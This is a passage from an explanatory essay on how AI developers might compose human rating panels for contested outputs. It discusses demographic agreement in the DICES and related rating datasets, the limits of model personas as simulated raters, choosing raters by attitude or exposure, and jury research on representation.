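Neither gender nor age had a significant effect on its own, but combinations of race and gender did. White men agreed with one another fairly often, mostly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters. White women's ratings had little in common with one another, so neither pattern shows in the figure for White raters as a whole. A developer that fills separate quotas for race and gender could miss such groups, since a panel of twelve with six men and six White members might include no White men.

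These results are tentative. To test them, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and checked how often chance produced an index as extreme as the real one. They ran many such tests, which makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the only figures in the table that remained significant were the index for White men, of whom there were only nine, and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else.

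Agreement was also low in every group. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, scored only 0.238, so a developer can't reliably predict how a rater will judge a particular conversation from the rater's race and gender. Gordon and colleagues likewise predicted toxicity ratings much better from a person's own earlier ratings than from their group memberships. The index measures agreement, not severity, so it does not show how many verdicts would change with different panel members.

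### Raters in other countries

In a larger dataset from the same analysis, 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions judged how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. Region mattered on its own here. The index was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction.

An average for a whole region can hide differences within it. For China and culturally related countries, the index was 1.00, which suggests that raters there had no distinctive view. But within that region, it was 2.23 for raters over 50 and 0.41 for those between 30 and 50. Age mattered in this dataset but not in DICES, so a developer can't assume a trait that matters for one task will matter for another. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest having a broad pool rate a small set of items first, then using the results to decide which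 groups to recruit for the rest.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared raters in the United States and India on 990 chatbot conversations. American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did. Women's ratings were similar to each other and clearly different from men's. On about a quarter of the conversations, the 40 raters split nearly evenly, with 15 to 25 on each side. A typical panel of three to five raters could easily miss such a split.

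Nineteen people rated conversations twice, four months apart, and answered about 10,000 questions each on average per round. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, which may not be many, but one did so 3,199 times. A developer that compares two small groups of inconsistent raters may mistake careless answers for a difference in values.

### Models with demographic personas

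Recruiting people from every relevant group is expensive, so a developer may want to fill some seats with a model told to answer as, say, a religious woman of 70. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets on political opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other topics.

They compared each prediction with a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share. In its basic form, the score is

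S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U)),

where P is the true spread of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is the uniform guess. The distance *d* is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one spread into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the uniform guess scores 0. For stability, the researchers actually divided by the average distance for the whole dataset instead of the distance for each question.

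The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. In the running example, 15% of religious people accept the assisted-dying reply, so the uniform guess of 50% is off by 35 percentage points. A model with a score of 40 would predict 36%, which is off by 21 points.

The results were worse in several areas that matter for contested outputs:

- Models predicted moral choices less well than answers to standard opinion surveys.
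- Asking the top models to represent a specific group lowered their scores by 9.9 points on average when the group was defined by religious practice and by 5.0 when it was defined by politics, but only by 1.2 for gender. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would usually be smaller.
- Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when people mostly agreed but made them worse when people were very divided. A 60/40 split on a yes-or-no question falls in the range where this training tended to hurt.

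These models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models probably predict opinion more accurately, since larger models did better and scores across eight models correlated strongly with performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting models reason longer did not help. Hu and colleagues could not test combinations of traits because their datasets had too few people in each combination. In DICES, such combinations revealed differences that did not appear when each trait was analyzed separately.

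In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had twenty newer models act as jurors, using twelve personas that ranged from very conservative to very liberal. The models produced 432,000 decisions on 500 invented criminal cases. Conservative personas gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, and liberal personas gave the most lenient. Most models also responded more favorably to a defendant's statement when the defendant's background matched the persona's politics. This match predicted the change in severity more consistently than how emotional or remorseful the statement was.

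These patterns resemble people's tendency to favor defendants similar to themselves, but the models may have been reproducing stereotypes. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write the cases, the defendants and the personas, and deliberately gave some defendants stereotypical backgrounds. The prompt also told each simulated juror that its background might affect its decision.

Wu's comparison with people could not settle the question. Twelve Americans judged 25 of the cases, but nearly all placed themselves near the political center, and they often overlooked the defendant's background. Wu therefore left the match between juror and defendant out of the human analysis. If people tend to miss a detail that affects models' verdicts, a panel of personas will exaggerate the effect of group membership.

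The choice of model also changed the results. On those 25 cases, people's ratings became 0.29 points harsher on a 15-point severity scale after they read the defendant's statement. One model's ratings became 0.92 points harsher, and another's became 0.50 points more lenient. A developer that fills panel seats with personas is therefore choosing the model's tendencies as well as the demographic mix.

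A developer could test personas on safety ratings with the DICES data by giving a model each of the 104 raters' profiles in turn, having it judge all 350 conversations, and comparing its answers with that rater's. The developer would then repeat the test with the profiles shuffled among the raters. If the shuffled profiles predicted the raters' answers equally well, the personas would be adding variety to the panel without representing the raters they describe.

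Even an accurate persona can't introduce an experience that the developer doesn't know about, and it has no stake in the outcome. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulations could take away marginalized communities' chances to influence decisions that affect them. Personas are more useful before a panel meets, when a developer can use them to generate possible objections and then ask people which ones they hold.

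### Demographics, attitudes or exposure

Demographic traits are easy to record, and outsiders can check the panel's makeup against census figures. But a panel of twelve can't cover every combination of traits. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and two genders make 24 combinations, and adding whether someone is religious makes 48. In the DICES paper, Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. If so, it may be better to ask about the experience or attitude itself.

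Attitudes usually predict judgments better. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite research showing that raters' attitudes toward racism affect how they label racist language. Suppose a third of the public thinks assisted dying is wrong, close to the share in Pew's survey. If 10% of them and 85% of everyone else accept the assisted-dying reply, overall acceptance is still 60%. Reserving four of twelve seats for people who think the practice is wrong would make the panel's estimate about as precise as that of 25 randomly chosen raters. In the earlier example, reserving seats for religious people made the estimate only as precise as that of 17.

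Whoever chooses the mix of attitudes on a panel could largely determine its verdicts. In most capital cases, American courts exclude people who are unwilling to impose the death penalty, a practice called death qualification. It is meant to ensure that jurors can apply the law, but it also affects how they judge guilt. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, death-qualified mock juries had a conviction rate 19% higher than other juries. They also imposed the death penalty 21% of the time, while the other juries never did.

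A developer could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose it screens out raters who say they could never accept a reply that presents assisted dying as a reasonable choice, because it thinks they cannot judge the reply with an open mind. The panel will then approve the reply more often because the developer has removed many of the people who object to it. Screening can make sense when the panel's only task is to apply a written policy. When the panel is supposed to represent the public, the developer should match the panel's attitudes to the population's, using a survey that it did not design for the purpose.

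A third option is to choose people who have been exposed to the harm in question. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study in which Black and LGBTQ raters, who belong to groups that toxic comments often target, gave significantly different toxicity ratings from other raters. Most of the moderators Gordon and colleagues interviewed also prioritized groups that the comments targeted. But group membership is only a rough measure of exposure, and a difference in ratings doesn't show whose were better.

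People with direct experience are most valuable when they know something the rest of the panel doesn't. But being at risk of harm from a reply doesn't settle whose view should prevail, because people at risk can want opposite replies. A patient with a terminal illness may want the chatbot to describe assisted dying as a reasonable option, while a disabled person who has often heard that a life like theirs is not worth living may find that description threatening. A panel made up only of people like them would be well informed, but its vote would not estimate public opinion. The developer could instead ask them for written objections and show these to a randomly selected panel before it votes.

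### Whether one member can speak for a group

A common objection to reserving seats is that no one person can represent a group. The rating data support it. Asian women in DICES agreed less with one another than with everyone else, so one of them would have represented the others poorly. In the running example, 15% of religious people accept the reply, so if a panel had one religious member, that person would accept it about one time in seven. That member may also feel pressure to give the view others expect from a religious person.

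Justice Thurgood Marshall answered the objection in *Peters v. Kiff*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about excluding Black people from juries. As Sommers quotes him, an excluded group need not "consistently vote as a class" for its absence to matter, because the jury loses "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance" in the case. On this view, a member's job is to notice things others might miss, not to report what the group thinks. Based on Sommers's results, the other members may also prepare and argue more carefully when the jury is mixed.

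Marshall's argument holds for a panel that talks, because one member can raise a point that the others then consider. Even on such a panel, Asch's experiments suggest that two members from a group are better than one, which is why Sommers put two Black members on each mixed jury. The argument does not hold for a panel that only counts votes, where a single religious rater adds one vote and no explanation. To estimate the share of religious people who accept an AI output, with a typical error of five percentage points, a developer would need about 51 religious raters.
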